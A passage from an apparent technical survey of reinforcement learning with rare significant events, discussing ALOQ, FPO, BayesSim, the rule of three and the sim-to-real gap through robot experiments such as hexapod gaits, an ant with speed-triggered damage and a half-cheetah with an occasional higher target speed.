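In the journal version, Paul and colleagues also compare ALOQ's gait with the best gait for an intact robot. When at least one leg was damaged, ALOQ's gait had an expected return of 77.7 and the other gait 65.5. Damage occurs 48% of the time, so this 12.2-point advantage adds about 5.8 points to J. ALOQ's gait would therefore be better overall even if its expected return on the intact robot were up to 11 points lower than the other gait's, which corresponds to walking about 0.22 metres per second more slowly.

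If failure earns zero, every successful run earns at least 100, so an average of 77.7 means ALOQ's gait fails in at least 22% of damaged cases. The best gait for the intact robot fails in at least 34%. If failure instead earns −100, these minimums would be 11% and 17%. Either way, starting with ALOQ's gait reduces the harm from damage, but the robot still needs to search for a new gait afterwards.

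For the physical test, the team allowed damage only to the two back legs, to limit the number of trials. This leaves nine configurations, and the robot is intact 72% of the time. ALOQ's gait, learned entirely in simulation, did better on the real robot than the best intact gait. Paul and colleagues attribute this to its performance in rare but important configurations, such as a shortened back leg. That example is not very rare, since by the assumed rates exactly one back leg is shortened and the other intact in 17% of cases.

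Both gaits did worse on the real robot than in simulation. With either gait, the undamaged hexapod travelled more than 1 metre in the simulator but at most 0.75 metres in reality. The two gaits ranked in the same order in both settings.

### An arm with unknown friction

In the second experiment, the policy sets a torque between 0 and 1 for each of an arm's three joints. A single number θ between 0.5 and 1 describes the friction, or rigidity, of the joints, and each joint ends up at an angle of torque/θ. If any angle exceeds 1, the joint is damaged and the cost is large.

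The experimenters started with a uniform distribution over θ, ran a baseline policy, and observed its returns with some added noise. They then replaced p(θ) with the posterior distribution given by Bayes' rule, in which the probability of each θ is proportional to its starting probability times the probability of the observed returns under that θ. ALOQ produced one policy by optimising the average return over 50 samples from the posterior. A second policy was optimal for the single most probable θ, and a third came from the version of ALOQ that selects θ at random.

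The most probable value of θ can be a poor guide. In an invented example, that value is 0.8 and the target requires an angle of 0.95. The best torque for θ = 0.8 is 0.76, but it damages the joint if the true θ is below 0.76, only 5% less than the estimate. At θ = 0.8, a torque of 0.70 leaves the joint at 0.875, short of the target, but this torque is safe for every θ down to 0.70.

Paul and colleagues tested the three policies on 1,000 values of θ drawn from a finer approximation of the posterior.

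| Policy | Average cost | Cost 0–20 | Cost 20–70 | Cost 70 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALOQ | 19.82 | 61.3% | 38.5% | 0.2% |
| Optimal for the most probable θ | 28.76 | 67.1% | 28.7% | 4.2% |
| ALOQ with random θ | 25.95 | none | 94.5% | 5.5% |

The policy for the most probable friction had the largest share of very good episodes, but also 21 times as many severe ones as ALOQ. ALOQ's severe rate of 0.2% is based on two episodes, so its true rate could be anywhere from about 0.02% to 0.7%, which is still well below the other two rates.

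Avoiding severe episodes may explain only part of ALOQ's lower average cost, although Paul and colleagues give this as the reason. With random θ, every ordinary episode has a cost of at least 20, so the severe ones can average at most about 128. If severe episodes have no higher average cost under the policy for the most probable θ, they add at most 5.4 points to that policy's average. Its average is 8.9 points above ALOQ's, so the rest of the gap must come from the policy's moderately bad episodes.

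Training and testing used the same posterior, and the "real" trials came from the simulator. The experiment therefore shows the value of accounting for uncertainty when the posterior is correct, but not what happens when it is wrong.

The meaning of p(θ) also changes in this experiment, because a leg breaks by chance, while friction is a fixed but unknown property of the arm. If the posterior gives a 0.2% probability to values of θ that lead to damage under a policy, an arm with such a value will be damaged every time it uses that policy. More trials can reduce uncertainty about friction, but they don't stop legs from breaking.

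### When the assumed probability is wrong

In the two-policy example, the slow policy, which always returns 90, is better than the fast policy only when p, the probability of the rare event, is above about 1 in 5,000. An error in estimating p changes the choice only if it puts the estimate on the wrong side of this threshold.

| True probability | J(fast) | Better policy | Loss per episode from the wrong choice |
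|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5 | fast | 9.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95.0 | fast | 5.0 |
| 1 in 5,010 | 90.0 | neither | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 49.9 | slow | 40.1 |
| 1 in 100 | −401 | slow | 491 |

Small errors near the threshold make little difference, because the two policies are then almost equally good. A large overestimate of p can lose at most 10 points per episode, the full advantage of speed, while a large underestimate can lose hundreds. Someone who is unsure of p can therefore justify a cautious estimate without being risk-averse.

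Better sampling does not help with this problem, because importance sampling and Bayesian quadrature both take p(θ) as given.

With several variables, even correct rates for each one don't determine how often failures coincide. If the hexapod's legs fail independently, both back legs are damaged in 0.15² = 2.25% of cases. If they only fail together, for instance in a bad fall, both are damaged in 15% of cases, although each leg's damage rate is the same. A gait that needs at least one good back leg therefore looks much safer if failures are assumed to be independent.

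### The rule of three

An experimenter who hopes to justify the fast policy can run real trials and see whether the event occurs. After n independent trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would have had only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

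By the rule of three, the experimenter needs about 15,000 trials (3 × 5,010) without a single event to bring the limit below 1 in 5,010. If one event occurs, the required number rises to about 23,800.

A safe system can easily fail this test. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, the fast policy is the better one, but there is only about a 22% chance that 15,000 trials will produce no event. At the hexapod task's time limit of five seconds per trial, 15,000 trials take about 21 hours of continuous walking. Hour-long trials would take 1.7 years. The trials also have to take place in the real world, because a simulator produces the event at whatever rate its designer sets.

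With only 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit is 1 in 1,000. At that rate the slow policy is better by 40 points, so the evidence does not yet justify the fast one.

### Inferring simulator settings from data

Fixed properties such as friction are easier to estimate than the rates of rare events, because every trial provides some information about them. Ramos, Possas and Fox (2019), in *BayesSim*, presented a method for this that treats the simulator as a black box. It has five steps:

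1. Draw many settings from a broad starting distribution and simulate the robot under each.
2. Summarise each run by a few statistics, such as the mean and variance of the changes in the robot's state.
3. Train a model to predict, from these statistics, the distribution of settings that could have produced them.
4. Give the model the statistics of real runs to obtain a posterior over the settings.
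5. Train the policy in the simulator with settings drawn from this posterior.

The posterior can have several peaks. For example, when a cart balances a pole, a long, light pole and a short, heavy one can produce the same motion. A method that returns only the best estimate would leave out one of these possibilities.

Ramos and colleagues also tested the method on a simulated robot that moves an object to a target on a table, with unknown friction between the object and the table. When the robot could slide the object only once, training on the posterior gave higher rewards near the true friction than training on the whole range of possible values. When the robot could keep pushing and correct its mistakes, training on the whole range worked very well. All the "real" data came from a simulator with known settings, so these tests did not involve the gap between simulation and reality.

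A narrow posterior can be harmful for a significant rare event. BayesSim estimates which settings explain the observed runs, while J depends on how often each setting will occur in future. Suppose a floor is icy once in 100 runs. There is about a 90% chance that ten runs all miss the ice, in which case the posterior concentrates on the friction of a dry floor. A policy trained on this posterior may never encounter ice in training, even though the original broad range included it.

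A related approach, offline domain randomisation, fits the training distribution q(θ) to a fixed set of real data while keeping some spread. *Statistical Guarantees for Offline Domain Randomization* (2025) notes that earlier versions had transferred to real systems better than hand-chosen uniform ranges, but nobody had established whether the fitted distribution converges to the real dynamics as the data grow. Even with guaranteed convergence, there would still need to be enough data to include the rare event.

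Work from 2025 has used BayesSim with physical robots. *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation* (2025) infers the length and stiffness of a flexible object, then retrains the policy on the posterior for use on a real robot without further tuning. *Posterior-driven Heuristic Support Adaptation in a Probabilistic Treatment of Real2Sim2Real* (2025) deals with a starting range that excludes the true value. Ordinary Bayesian inference cannot recover from this because a value with a starting probability of zero stays at zero regardless of the data. The method therefore moves the range during inference.

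### Events the simulator cannot produce

All of these methods search among settings that the simulator offers. Paul and colleagues argue that ALOQ doesn't need a perfect simulator, since p(θ) can represent uncertainty about the physical world. This works for an unknown friction coefficient, but if the simulator has no model of heat, no value of θ will produce a failure caused by an overheating motor.

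*The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2025) lists many such omissions. Simulators rarely model batteries, whose voltage drops under load and with age, so a real robot may lack the torque for a fast movement that succeeded in simulation. They also commonly leave out wear and temperature, and simplify how surfaces stick, slip and deform on contact. A policy may even do well in simulation only by exploiting these errors.

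Aljalbout and colleagues define the performance gap as the absolute difference between a policy's expected return in simulation and in reality. If the simulator in the two-policy example cannot produce the rare event, the gap is 50.1 points for the fast policy and zero for the slow one. The fast policy then ranks first in simulation, and neither active selection nor importance weights can correct the ranking. Real-world trials without a failure can still put an upper bound on the failure probability, because the rule of three applies to any observable failure, including one that nobody thought to simulate.

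More data from ordinary operation may not expose the problem. According to *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, physical parameters cannot be reliably identified when they produce indistinguishable trajectories. The friction experiment avoided this because the same θ determined both the arm's ordinary movements and the torque at which a joint failed. On a real arm, friction and breaking strength are separate properties, so a thousand gentle movements may reveal the friction precisely but show only that the joint can withstand gentle movements.

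One remedy is to learn a correction to the simulator from the differences between simulated and real runs. *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation* (Yu and Liu, 2025) infers such a correction together with up to 39 physical parameters. The method keeps a distribution over the possibilities because no single setting of an incomplete simulator can explain the real data, and a close fit to a few runs may be misleading. When the robot detects an anomaly that suggests its policy may fail, the method retrains the policy in the corrected simulator.

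Yu and Liu demonstrated this on a wheeled robot that had to cross snow with a broken axle. As with the archive of gaits, the robot adapts after the damage occurs. The method doesn't estimate how often axles break, which a designer would need to know to choose the best policy beforehand.

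## A four-legged robot that is damaged when it runs too fast

ALOQ could search the hexapod's archive because six numbers described each gait, but it cannot train a neural network that controls every joint directly. Fingerprint policy optimisation (FPO), which Paul and colleagues presented in its final form in 2019, trains the network with a policy gradient method and uses Bayesian optimisation only to choose the distribution q(θ) for the next batch of episodes. FPO requires the same knowledge of p(θ) and control over θ as ALOQ.

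### Judging a distribution by the next policy

The policy after an update depends on the policy before it and on the batch, and the parameters ψ of q determine which settings the batch contains. FPO therefore treats the expected return of the next policy as a function of ψ and the current policy, and learns this function from experience. Each iteration has five steps:

1. Draw settings from q and run the current policy in them.
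2. Give the batch to TRPO, which updates the policy.
3. Run the new policy across the whole range of θ and estimate its J, using the natural probabilities p(θ).
4. Add the result to the data of a Gaussian process, together with ψ and a short summary of the old policy.
5. Choose the ψ with the highest μ + 2σ, where μ and σ describe the model's prediction of J after the next update.

Suppose the agent in the two-policy example uses the fast mode in half of its episodes, and each update raises or lowers this share by 0.1. The fast mode is 40.1 points worse on average, so J rises by 4 when the share falls and drops by 4 when it grows. If the rare event occurs at its natural rate of 0.001 in a batch of 100 episodes, about 95% of updates go the wrong way, and J drops by 3.6 on average. If the event occurs in half of the episodes, almost every update goes the right way, and J rises by 4. After a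 few updates of each kind, the Gaussian process should predict a higher J for the second distribution.

OFFER evaluates q by the variance of the gradient, while FPO evaluates it by the result of the update, which requires the extra simulations in step 3. These take little computation when θ has only two values. For continuous θ, FPO uses numerical integration, which is practical for one or two variables but would soon take a lot of computation for more.

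### Why FPO accepts a biased gradient

FPO does not weight its episodes by p/q. TRPO therefore estimates the gradient of the average return under q, which differs from J.

This error may do no harm in a single update. When the rare event occurs in half of all episodes, the fast policy appears to be worth −24,950 instead of 49.9, but both values are below the slow policy's 90. The biased and true gradients therefore point in the same direction, and the biased one is much less noisy. Weights would remove the bias, but they have the drawbacks described for OFFER.

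The bias does harm when q makes an unimportant event look important. If the true probability were 1 in 100,000, the fast policy would be better by 9.5 points. Sampling the event half the time would still push the agent towards the slow policy, and J would fall by about 1 with each update. This fall would show up in step 3, where FPO measures J with the natural probabilities, and the model would gradually lead FPO to choose a q with fewer events. FPO thus corrects the bias through its choice of q, instead of correcting each return as importance sampling does.

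FPO keeps an update even if it lowers J, and this safeguard only makes FPO less likely to choose the same ψ for a similar policy later. FPO also chooses ψ based only on the next update, so it may pass over a distribution that gains little now but would lead to a larger gain later. Paul and colleagues suggest an objective that covers several updates as future work.

### Two summaries of the current policy

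The best ψ changes as the policy improves, so the Gaussian process needs an input that identifies the policy. The largest network in these experiments has two hidden layers of 100 units and about 22,000 parameters, which is too many to use as that input. FPO instead uses a short summary of the policy, called a fingerprint.

To build the state fingerprint, FPO collects the states the policy visited while FPO was estimating J, and fits a bell curve to each dimension. It builds the action fingerprint the same way from the policy's actions. Both fingerprints also include the training iteration number. The action fingerprint is far shorter for a simulated robot with 111 state dimensions and eight motors.

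FPO compares two fingerprints using the Hellinger distance, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The model predicts similar results for two updates if their values of ψ, iteration numbers and fingerprints are all similar.

A bell curve describes a robot's movement crudely, but it only has to separate a policy that runs from one that walks, since these may need different training distributions. In their conference slides, Paul and colleagues give the purpose as "disambiguation, not accurate representation". The Gaussian process does need some information about behaviour. With the iteration number alone, it could not relate ψ to the results and treated all differences in J as noise.

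### Walking towards an uncertain cliff

In the first test, the only state variable is the agent's position. The agent starts near 0 and moves about 0.025 per step in either direction, with a little random variation. In each step it earns a reward equal to its position, so it should walk as far as it safely can. A cliff stands at 1 + θ, where θ lies between 0 and 1 and follows a Beta(2,1) distribution, so the chance that the cliff lies below 1 + t is t². Falling subtracts 5,000 from the reward and ends the episode.

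A simplified calculation shows where the agent should stop. Suppose it has 450 steps left when it arrives, holds its position exactly, and falls on arrival if it falls at all. (The agent earns about 1 point per step near the cliff, so the returns in the experiment suggest episodes of roughly 500 steps.)

| Stopping point | Chance of a fall | Return without a fall | J | J if a fall costs nothing |
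|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0 | 450 | 450 | 450 |
| 1.04 | 0.16% | 468 | 459 | 467 |
| 1.10 | 1% | 495 | 440 | 490 |
| 1.20 | 4% | 540 | 318 | 518 |
| 1.33 | 11% | 600 | −22 | 533 |
| 1.50 | 25% | 675 | −744 | 506 |

In episodes without a fall, going further always increases the return, but the best stopping point is about 1.04, where the agent falls once in 625 episodes. A batch of 10,000 steps holds about 20 episodes, so a naïve learner at this point would wait 31 batches on average for a fall, and would see reason to go further in each of them. At 1.10, 82% of batches still contain no fall. Falls become common only after the policy has become bad, which makes this problem harder than one with a fixed event rate.

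Paul and colleagues ran each method from 10 random starts. FPO with the state fingerprint had a median return of 441.5, and the middle half of its runs lay between 427 and 450. Naïve training had a median of −135.5, with the middle half between −1,479 and 243. The typical naïve policy therefore did worse than an agent that stayed near its starting point, which would earn about zero.

A baseline that picked ψ at random in each iteration reached 358.9. It was about as consistent as FPO, but even its better runs scored clearly below FPO's. ALOQ reached only 57.2. It searches directly over the policy's parameters, and even this tiny network has 47, which is too many for such a method.

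The action fingerprint gave a slightly lower median of 432.6 and much less consistent results. The environment uses only the sign of the action, so an action of 0.1 and an action of 10 move the agent equally far. Two policies can therefore have very different action fingerprints but still behave identically.

Paul and colleagues also removed the penalty, so that a fall only ended the episode. Naïve training became far more stable and learned a good policy. The cliff's position was as uncertain as before, which suggests that the size of the loss had caused most of the trouble. However, removing the penalty also changes how often a good policy falls. In the simplified calculation, the best stopping point moves to 1.33, where about 90% of batches include a fall. FPO still did better than naïve training, so choosing q can help even when no rare event dominates the return.

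### The ant and its damage

The second test uses Ant, a standard simulated robot with a round torso and four legs. Each leg has two hinges, and the policy sets the torque on all eight. Paul and colleagues changed the task so that a speed above 2 carries a 5% chance of damage, which brings a large penalty and ends the episode. Their paper does not name the damaged part, but the slides describe the damage as joint damage. The slides also describe the ordinary reward as proportional to speed.

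The paper also doesn't state the size of the penalty, but its results allow an estimate. If at most 5% of the naïve policy's episodes ended in damage, and the rest earned at least as much as FPO's episodes, the penalty must have been at least about 46,000. Running fast would then lower the average return by 2,300 points per episode, several times what FPO's policy earned.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median return | Upper quartile |
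|---|---|---|---|
| FPO, state fingerprint | 490.6 | 674.2 | 713.3 |
| FPO, action fingerprint | 408.1 | 519.4 | 629.7 |
| Random q | 460.3 | 575.6 | 640.4 |
| Enumeration of θ | 255.7 | 273.4 | 285.6 |
| Naïve training | −1,746.9 | −1,669.4 | −1,585.2 |

The naïve learner's return fell sharply after about 1,000 updates, when its policy began to exceed a speed of 2. Until then, running faster had improved the return. The final naïve policies exceeded a speed of 2 about half of the time.

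The results for FPO and random q are much closer. Their ranges overlap, and Paul and colleagues found no significant difference between the final policies, which also ran at nearly the same speed. FPO had settled on a damage rate of about 0.5, and random q drew its rate uniformly from 0 to 1, which also averages 0.5. Policies trained at a fixed rate between 0.3 and 0.7 performed about as well as FPO by the end, but learned more slowly.

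The OFFER experiments did not include a comparison with fixed rates like these. On this task, most of the final benefit comes from making damage common, and FPO's choice of rate mainly saves time. An experimenter who already knew that damage was the important setting could have fixed the rate at 0.5 and skipped the Gaussian process.

The exact rate matters so little because the best policy is the same at all of these rates. The average penalty for speed is already large enough at the natural rate of 5% that the ant should stay below a speed of 2, and this is still true at 50%, where the average penalty is ten times larger. The biased gradient therefore leads to the right policy. In the cliff task, the best stopping point depends on the distribution of θ, so random q gives the agent a different target in every iteration. This may be why FPO's advantage is clearer in that task.

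### Meeting the event without learning from it

The naïve learner must have seen damage many times, although Paul and colleagues explain its result by saying that it doesn't see damage often enough. A batch contains 12,500 steps, and an episode in the standard version of Gym's *Ant* lasts at most 1,000 steps. At 12 episodes per batch, 100 updates of a fast policy would include 1,200 episodes and about 60 cases of damage.

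If an event had a probability of one in a million per episode, a learner could run 12,000 episodes and still have about a 99% chance of never encountering it. Changing the update rule can't help when the event is absent from the data, so the experimenter has to search the settings for it. If the event is in the data and the policy still doesn't improve, the problem may be how the learner uses its batches.

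Paul and colleagues built FPO on rllab, whose guide *Implementing New Algorithms (Advanced)* explains that the batch size counts time steps and that the program lets the last episode finish. A batch of 12,500 steps therefore holds 12 or 13 full-length episodes, or more if some end early. If each episode has a 5% risk of damage, 54% of batches with 12 episodes contain no damage (0.95¹²), as do 51% of batches with 13.

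The real number of episodes per batch could be higher, because the library sets the maximum episode length separately and the paper does not state it. The standard reward includes 1 point for each step the ant stays upright. Over 1,000 steps, those points would exceed FPO's median return, so the modified task must have differed in its reward, its length or both. If episodes lasted 500 steps, a batch would hold 25 of them, and only 28% of batches would contain no damage.

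### Why a larger penalty does not push harder

TRPO limits each policy update, so a batch that includes damage cannot change the policy in proportion to the penalty. *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control* (2016) describes this as a limit on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies, which measures how much their action distributions differ. For the ant, the limit was 0.01. An update that shifted all eight average torques equally and left their random variation unchanged could move each average by at most 5% of the torque's standard deviation.

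The step before TRPO's final checks has the form

Δ = √(2δ / gᵀF⁻¹g) · F⁻¹g,

where δ is the limit, g is the estimated gradient and F is a matrix that describes how strongly each parameter affects the policy. If every return in the batch becomes ten times larger, g does too. The second factor then grows tenfold, the square root shrinks tenfold, and the step stays the same.

Many programs remove the scale even earlier. The library garage, which has the same structure as rllab, rescales the advantages in each batch to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 by default. The advantage of an action is the amount by which its result exceeded expectations. If this rescaling is applied to whole episodes, and all undamaged episodes earn the same, a batch of 12 gets the following scores.

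| Damaged episodes | Chance at a 5% rate | Chance at a 50% rate | Score of a damaged episode | Score of the others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 0.02% | none | depends on ordinary differences |
| 1 | 34% | 0.3% | −3.3 | +0.3 |
| 2 | 10% | 1.6% | −2.2 | +0.4 |
| 6 | 0.001% | 23% | −1 | +1 |

The table omits the penalty because the scores are the same whether it is 5,000 or 50,000. In a batch without damage, the same rescaling enlarges the small rewards for running faster until they also have a standard deviation of 1. Batches with and without damage can therefore move the policy about equally far.

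This may explain why naïve training fails, although Paul and colleagues did not test the explanation. Suppose each batch without damage moves the policy one unit towards speed and each batch with damage moves it one unit back. With 12 episodes per batch, about 54% of batches have no damage and 46% have some, so the policy drifts towards speed by an average of 0.54 − 0.46 = 0.08 units per update. The direction of the drift depends on how many batches include damage, when it should depend on the size of the penalty.

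With 25 episodes per batch, the same calculation gives a drift of 0.44 units towards caution, so naïve training should have worked. Counting batches can therefore fully explain the failure only if the episodes were long.

A second difficulty is that even a batch with damage may fail to push the ant towards a lower speed. When one fast episode out of 12 ends in damage, the other 11 may have been just as fast but luckier. The update discourages whatever the ant did in the damaged episode, most of which had nothing to do with speed. The earlier bound on the signal-to-noise ratio of policy gradients, √ε for one episode, gives some idea of the scale. Averaging over 12 episodes multiplies the bound by √12, so the ratio is at most 0.77 at a damage rate of 5% and 2.4 at 50%. At the natural rate, the noise in a batch therefore exceeds the signal.

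If either account is right, larger batches should help. With 60 episodes per batch, fewer than 5% of batches would contain no damage, and the bound would rise to 1.7. This would take about 60,000 steps per update but would not require control over θ. Paul and colleagues report only one batch size for the ant. The batches were even smaller in the earlier arm experiments, where TRPO failed to improve over 10,000 calls at the same 5% risk.

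### What enumeration adds

The enumeration baseline partly tests whether TRPO's step limit alone prevented learning. It runs episodes under every value of θ and weights them by p(θ), so each update accounts for damage at the correct rate, but TRPO still limits the step. Enumeration should have failed like naïve training if the limit alone was responsible, and worked if the problem was the limit combined with batches that lacked the event.

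It reached a median of 273.4, about 1,940 points above naïve training, which supports the second account. But it scored about 400 points below FPO and 300 below random q, even though both use a biased gradient. Missed events cannot explain this gap, because enumeration always includes them.

One possible reason is that enumeration's weights waste data. While the ant's speed stays below 2, θ has no effect, so an episode with θ set to damage is as useful for learning to walk as any other, but enumeration still gives it a small weight. If half of a 12-episode batch came from each value of θ, the weights of 0.95 and 0.05 would leave only as much information about walking as 6.6 equally weighted episodes, whereas FPO would use all 12.

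Occasional damage could also lower the average, since a policy that exceeded the limit in about one episode in six would lose 400 points. But the middle half of the ten enumeration runs ended between 256 and 286, and such a narrow spread seems more likely if all of them learned a slow gait. The paper shows the speeds of the FPO, random and naïve policies on this task, but not of the enumeration policies, so the reason is uncertain.

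### Clipped rewards and limited updates

Some methods limit the rewards themselves. DQN, a program for learning Atari games, clipped every reward to the range from −1 to 1 so that the same settings would work for many games. *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) reports that clipping reduced the span of typical gradient sizes across most games from more than six orders of magnitude to almost four. Pop-Art, which instead rescales the learning targets using running estimates of their average and spread, reduced the span to less than two.

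Clipping is dangerous for a significant rare event because it changes the objective. In the two-policy example, suppose a program limits every return to between −100 and 100. The fast policy's average becomes 0.999 × 100 − 0.001 × 100 = 99.8, which is higher than the slow policy's 90, so the learner would choose the wrong policy even with unlimited data. The Atari results show a milder form of the same effect, since performance was worse in some games without clipping, which the paper attributes to a change in the nature of the problem.

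A running scale such as Pop-Art's changes less from batch to batch than a scale computed afresh for each one, so a disaster stays large compared with ordinary rewards. But the ordinary rewards may then become too small to learn from. With a 5% chance of losing 46,000 points, the standard deviation is about 10,000, and dividing by it shrinks a 50-point difference between two gaits to 0.005.

Removing the limit on the step would not obviously help either. In *Benchmarking Deep Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control*, TRPO did better than REINFORCE on most tasks. On the ordinary ant, its return averaged 730 over all of training, compared with 548 for REINFORCE. Even with a small learning rate, some of REINFORCE's steps changed the policy greatly, which may have led it to settle too early on poor solutions. A penalty of 46,000 would probably make such changes worse.

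Limits on updates can also slow the return to caution. *DCPO* (2025), a paper on training language models, examines methods that limit the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities. If an update can raise a probability by at most 20%, an action with a probability of 0.5 can gain 0.1, while one with a probability of 0.01 can gain only 0.002. The paper is about rare actions rather than rare environment settings, but slowing down becomes a rare action once a robot runs nearly all the time, and the policy may need many updates to recover it. TRPO limits the average change instead of each ratio, so this arithmetic does not apply to it directly.

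### Heat in physical four-legged robots

In 2026, researchers trained physical four-legged robots to protect their motors, mostly from heat. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) gave the policy the motor temperatures as an input and added rewards for keeping them within limits. With an ordinary policy, their Unitree A1 robot, carrying a 3 kg load, stopped after about 7 minutes because its overheating protection cut in. It walked for more than 27 minutes with the new policy and followed its speed commands about as well.

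*Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance* (2026) deals with rougher ground, where constant caution would reduce performance too much. It first trains a policy for difficult terrain without accounting for heat. A second policy then learns to adjust the first one's output, using a thermal model of the whole robot, so that the robot can perform at full strength while its motors are cool and put less strain on them when they are hot.

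Unlike the ant's damage, overheating follows predictably from how the robot walks. Sampling it more often would not be enough, because the penalty comes long after the actions that cause it. With the ant's discount factor of 0.99 and the standard task's 0.05 seconds per step, a penalty that arrives after seven minutes is multiplied by about 10⁻³⁷, so an event can occur in every long run and still have almost no influence on learning.

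In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) avoid the delay by penalising predicted motor temperatures. They fitted a thermal model to two runs of a Unitree Go2 robot. It predicts the temperatures of all twelve motors with a typical error below 1°C, including on other robots of the same type. The model uses the torques and joint speeds of a gait to calculate the temperatures at which the motors would eventually settle, and the reward penalises the highest of these. The policy therefore gets feedback within a single stride on heating that would happen much later, and it needs no temperature readings.

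The same idea could remove the random damage from the ant's task. A designer who knew the damage rule could replace the 5% risk of losing 46,000 points with a fixed penalty of 2,300 points for every episode in which the ant exceeds a speed of 2. J would stay the same for every policy, apart from the reward lost when an episode ends early, and every fast episode would reflect the expected loss from speeding. This requires a formula for the risk. In a detailed simulator, where damage depends on how forces build up in the joints during a stumble, the designer may have no such formula and may have to set θ and run the episodes.

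## Rare large rewards in running and in choosing a partner

The ant's rare event was a loss, but significant rare events can also be gains. Paul and colleagues also tested FPO on the half-cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs in a vertical plane. In 98% of episodes, the target speed is 2, and the reward falls linearly as the robot's speed moves away from it. In the other 2%, the target speed is 4 and the robot can earn a large bonus, but the policy does not observe the target.

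### A target speed that occasionally doubles

Most of the baselines are the same as for the ant. EPOpt normally trains on the worst episodes of each batch, but here it trained on the best ones because the rare event is a gain. Each method ran from 10 random starts.

| Method | Lower quartile | Median return | Upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|
| FPO, state fingerprint | 3,913.7 | 5,464.0 | 5,905.5 |
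| FPO, action fingerprint | 4,435.6 | 5,231.8 | 5,897.6 |
| EPOpt, best episodes | 803.6 | 4,066.0 | 4,421.0 |
| Enumeration of θ | 2,442.8 | 2,796.0 | 3,428.4 |
| Random q | 1,722.3 | 2,132.6 | 2,645.5 |
| OFFER | 1,093.9 | 1,097.4 | 1,111.2 |
| Naïve training | 1,059.9 | 1,071.1 | 1,086.0 |

FPO's median is 4,393 points above that of naïve training. If FPO's policy does no better than the naïve one in ordinary episodes, the whole difference comes from the 2% of episodes with the higher target. FPO's policy must earn about 220,000 points more in each of those episodes (4,393/0.02), which gives an idea of the size of the bonus.

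Paul and colleagues recorded the speed at every step of 100 episodes per method. The naïve policies stayed close to 2, as if there were no higher target. Speeds under enumeration and FPO were spread between 2 and 4, and slightly more of FPO's were near 4.

A compromise between the two speeds is probably not the best policy. Suppose that each unit of speed away from the target costs c points in ordinary episodes and k points in rare ones. Between 2 and 4, running one unit faster changes the expected return by

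0.02k − 0.98c.

This does not depend on the current speed, so the best constant speed is 4 if k is more than 49 times c, and 2 if it is less. Since FPO's faster policies earned far more, the best speed would be 4, though an intermediate speed could be best if the bonus does not fall linearly with speed. The spread may come from the robot's acceleration at the start, from changes of speed within each stride, or from runs that learned different gaits. One variant of FPO, which chooses ψ to learn as much as possible about the highest achievable J, had a lower median (4,091) but an upper quartile of 7,247, so there are better policies than the ones FPO usually finds.

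FPO started with an event probability of about 0.5 and raised it to about 0.6 once the cheetah could consistently run faster than 2. The resulting bias is harmless under the same linear assumption. At a rate of 0.6, running faster is worthwhile if 0.6k is more than 0.4c, which is true whenever k is more than 49c.

Naïve training had two obstacles. If episodes last 1,000 steps, a batch holds about 12, and 78% of batches contain no rare episode (0.98¹²). Even when a batch does contain one, a robot that runs at 2 is far from the new target and may receive too little of the bonus to learn to speed up. The second obstacle could also explain OFFER's result, because OFFER makes a setting more common only when it produces large gradients.

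Random q averages a rate of 0.5, close to FPO's 0.6, but its median return was less than half of FPO's. Paul and colleagues conclude that active selection is the key to a good policy on this task. The average rate cannot explain the gap, so the variation in q from one batch to the next may itself lower returns. On the ant, the two methods ended up about equal.

EPOpt drew episodes at the natural rate and, after a warm-up, kept only the best fifth. If these include every rare episode, the share of rare episodes rises from 2% to 10%. Because it discarded the rest, EPOpt needed about five times as many samples as FPO. It began to improve only after about 4,000 iterations, and its lower quartile is below that of naïve training, so some runs never found the bonus.

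A more recent method keeps all episodes but gives rare high rewards more influence. *Tail-Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) picks a reward threshold at random and maximises the logarithm of the probability of exceeding it. For rewards between 0 and 1, the expected reward is the average of these probabilities over all thresholds. The logarithm divides each threshold's gradient by the probability of exceeding that threshold, so a threshold that only 2% of episodes exceed gets 50 times the weight it has in the expected reward. The gains were largest where high rewards were rare or where training was drawn towards a common but inferior behaviour. This objective differs from J, so it can favour a rare high reward that is too small to be worth pursuing on average.

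### Waiting for a willing partner

*Reinforcement Learning with Rare Significant Events* (Ecoffet, Fontbonne and colleagues, 2021) studies an agent that has to find a partner for a joint task, such as hunting large prey. At each step the agent meets one candidate, who is willing to cooperate with probability p and otherwise refuses any offer. The agent cannot influence p, and the experimenters kept it fixed during training.

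The agent and the candidate each announce an investment between 0 and 15, and each then accepts or declines. If both accept, the agent earns

5x + 5y − x²/2,

where x is its own investment and y is the partner's. The episode then ends, so the agent can earn only one reward. There are 31 kinds of willing partner, which invest 0, 0.5, 1 and so on up to 15, and each accepts only if x is at least as large as y. Without a deal, the episode ends after 100/p steps. An agent that never agrees therefore meets 100 willing partners on average, whatever the value of p.

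The best available partner invests as much as the agent does. The reward is then 10x − x²/2, which peaks at 50 when x = 10. Waiting does not reduce the return because the task has no discounting. If the 31 kinds are equally common, an agent that invests 10 and accepts only partners who invest 9.5 or 10 has an expected return of 48.7. An agent that accepts the first willing partner has an expected return of at most 28.1, which it gets by investing 7.5.

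A willing partner, unlike the half-cheetah's higher target, can appear at any step, as in the 2008 definition by Frank and colleagues. Even at p = 0.1, the lowest value tested, practically every episode contains many willing partners, but steps at which the agent's decision matters are rare.

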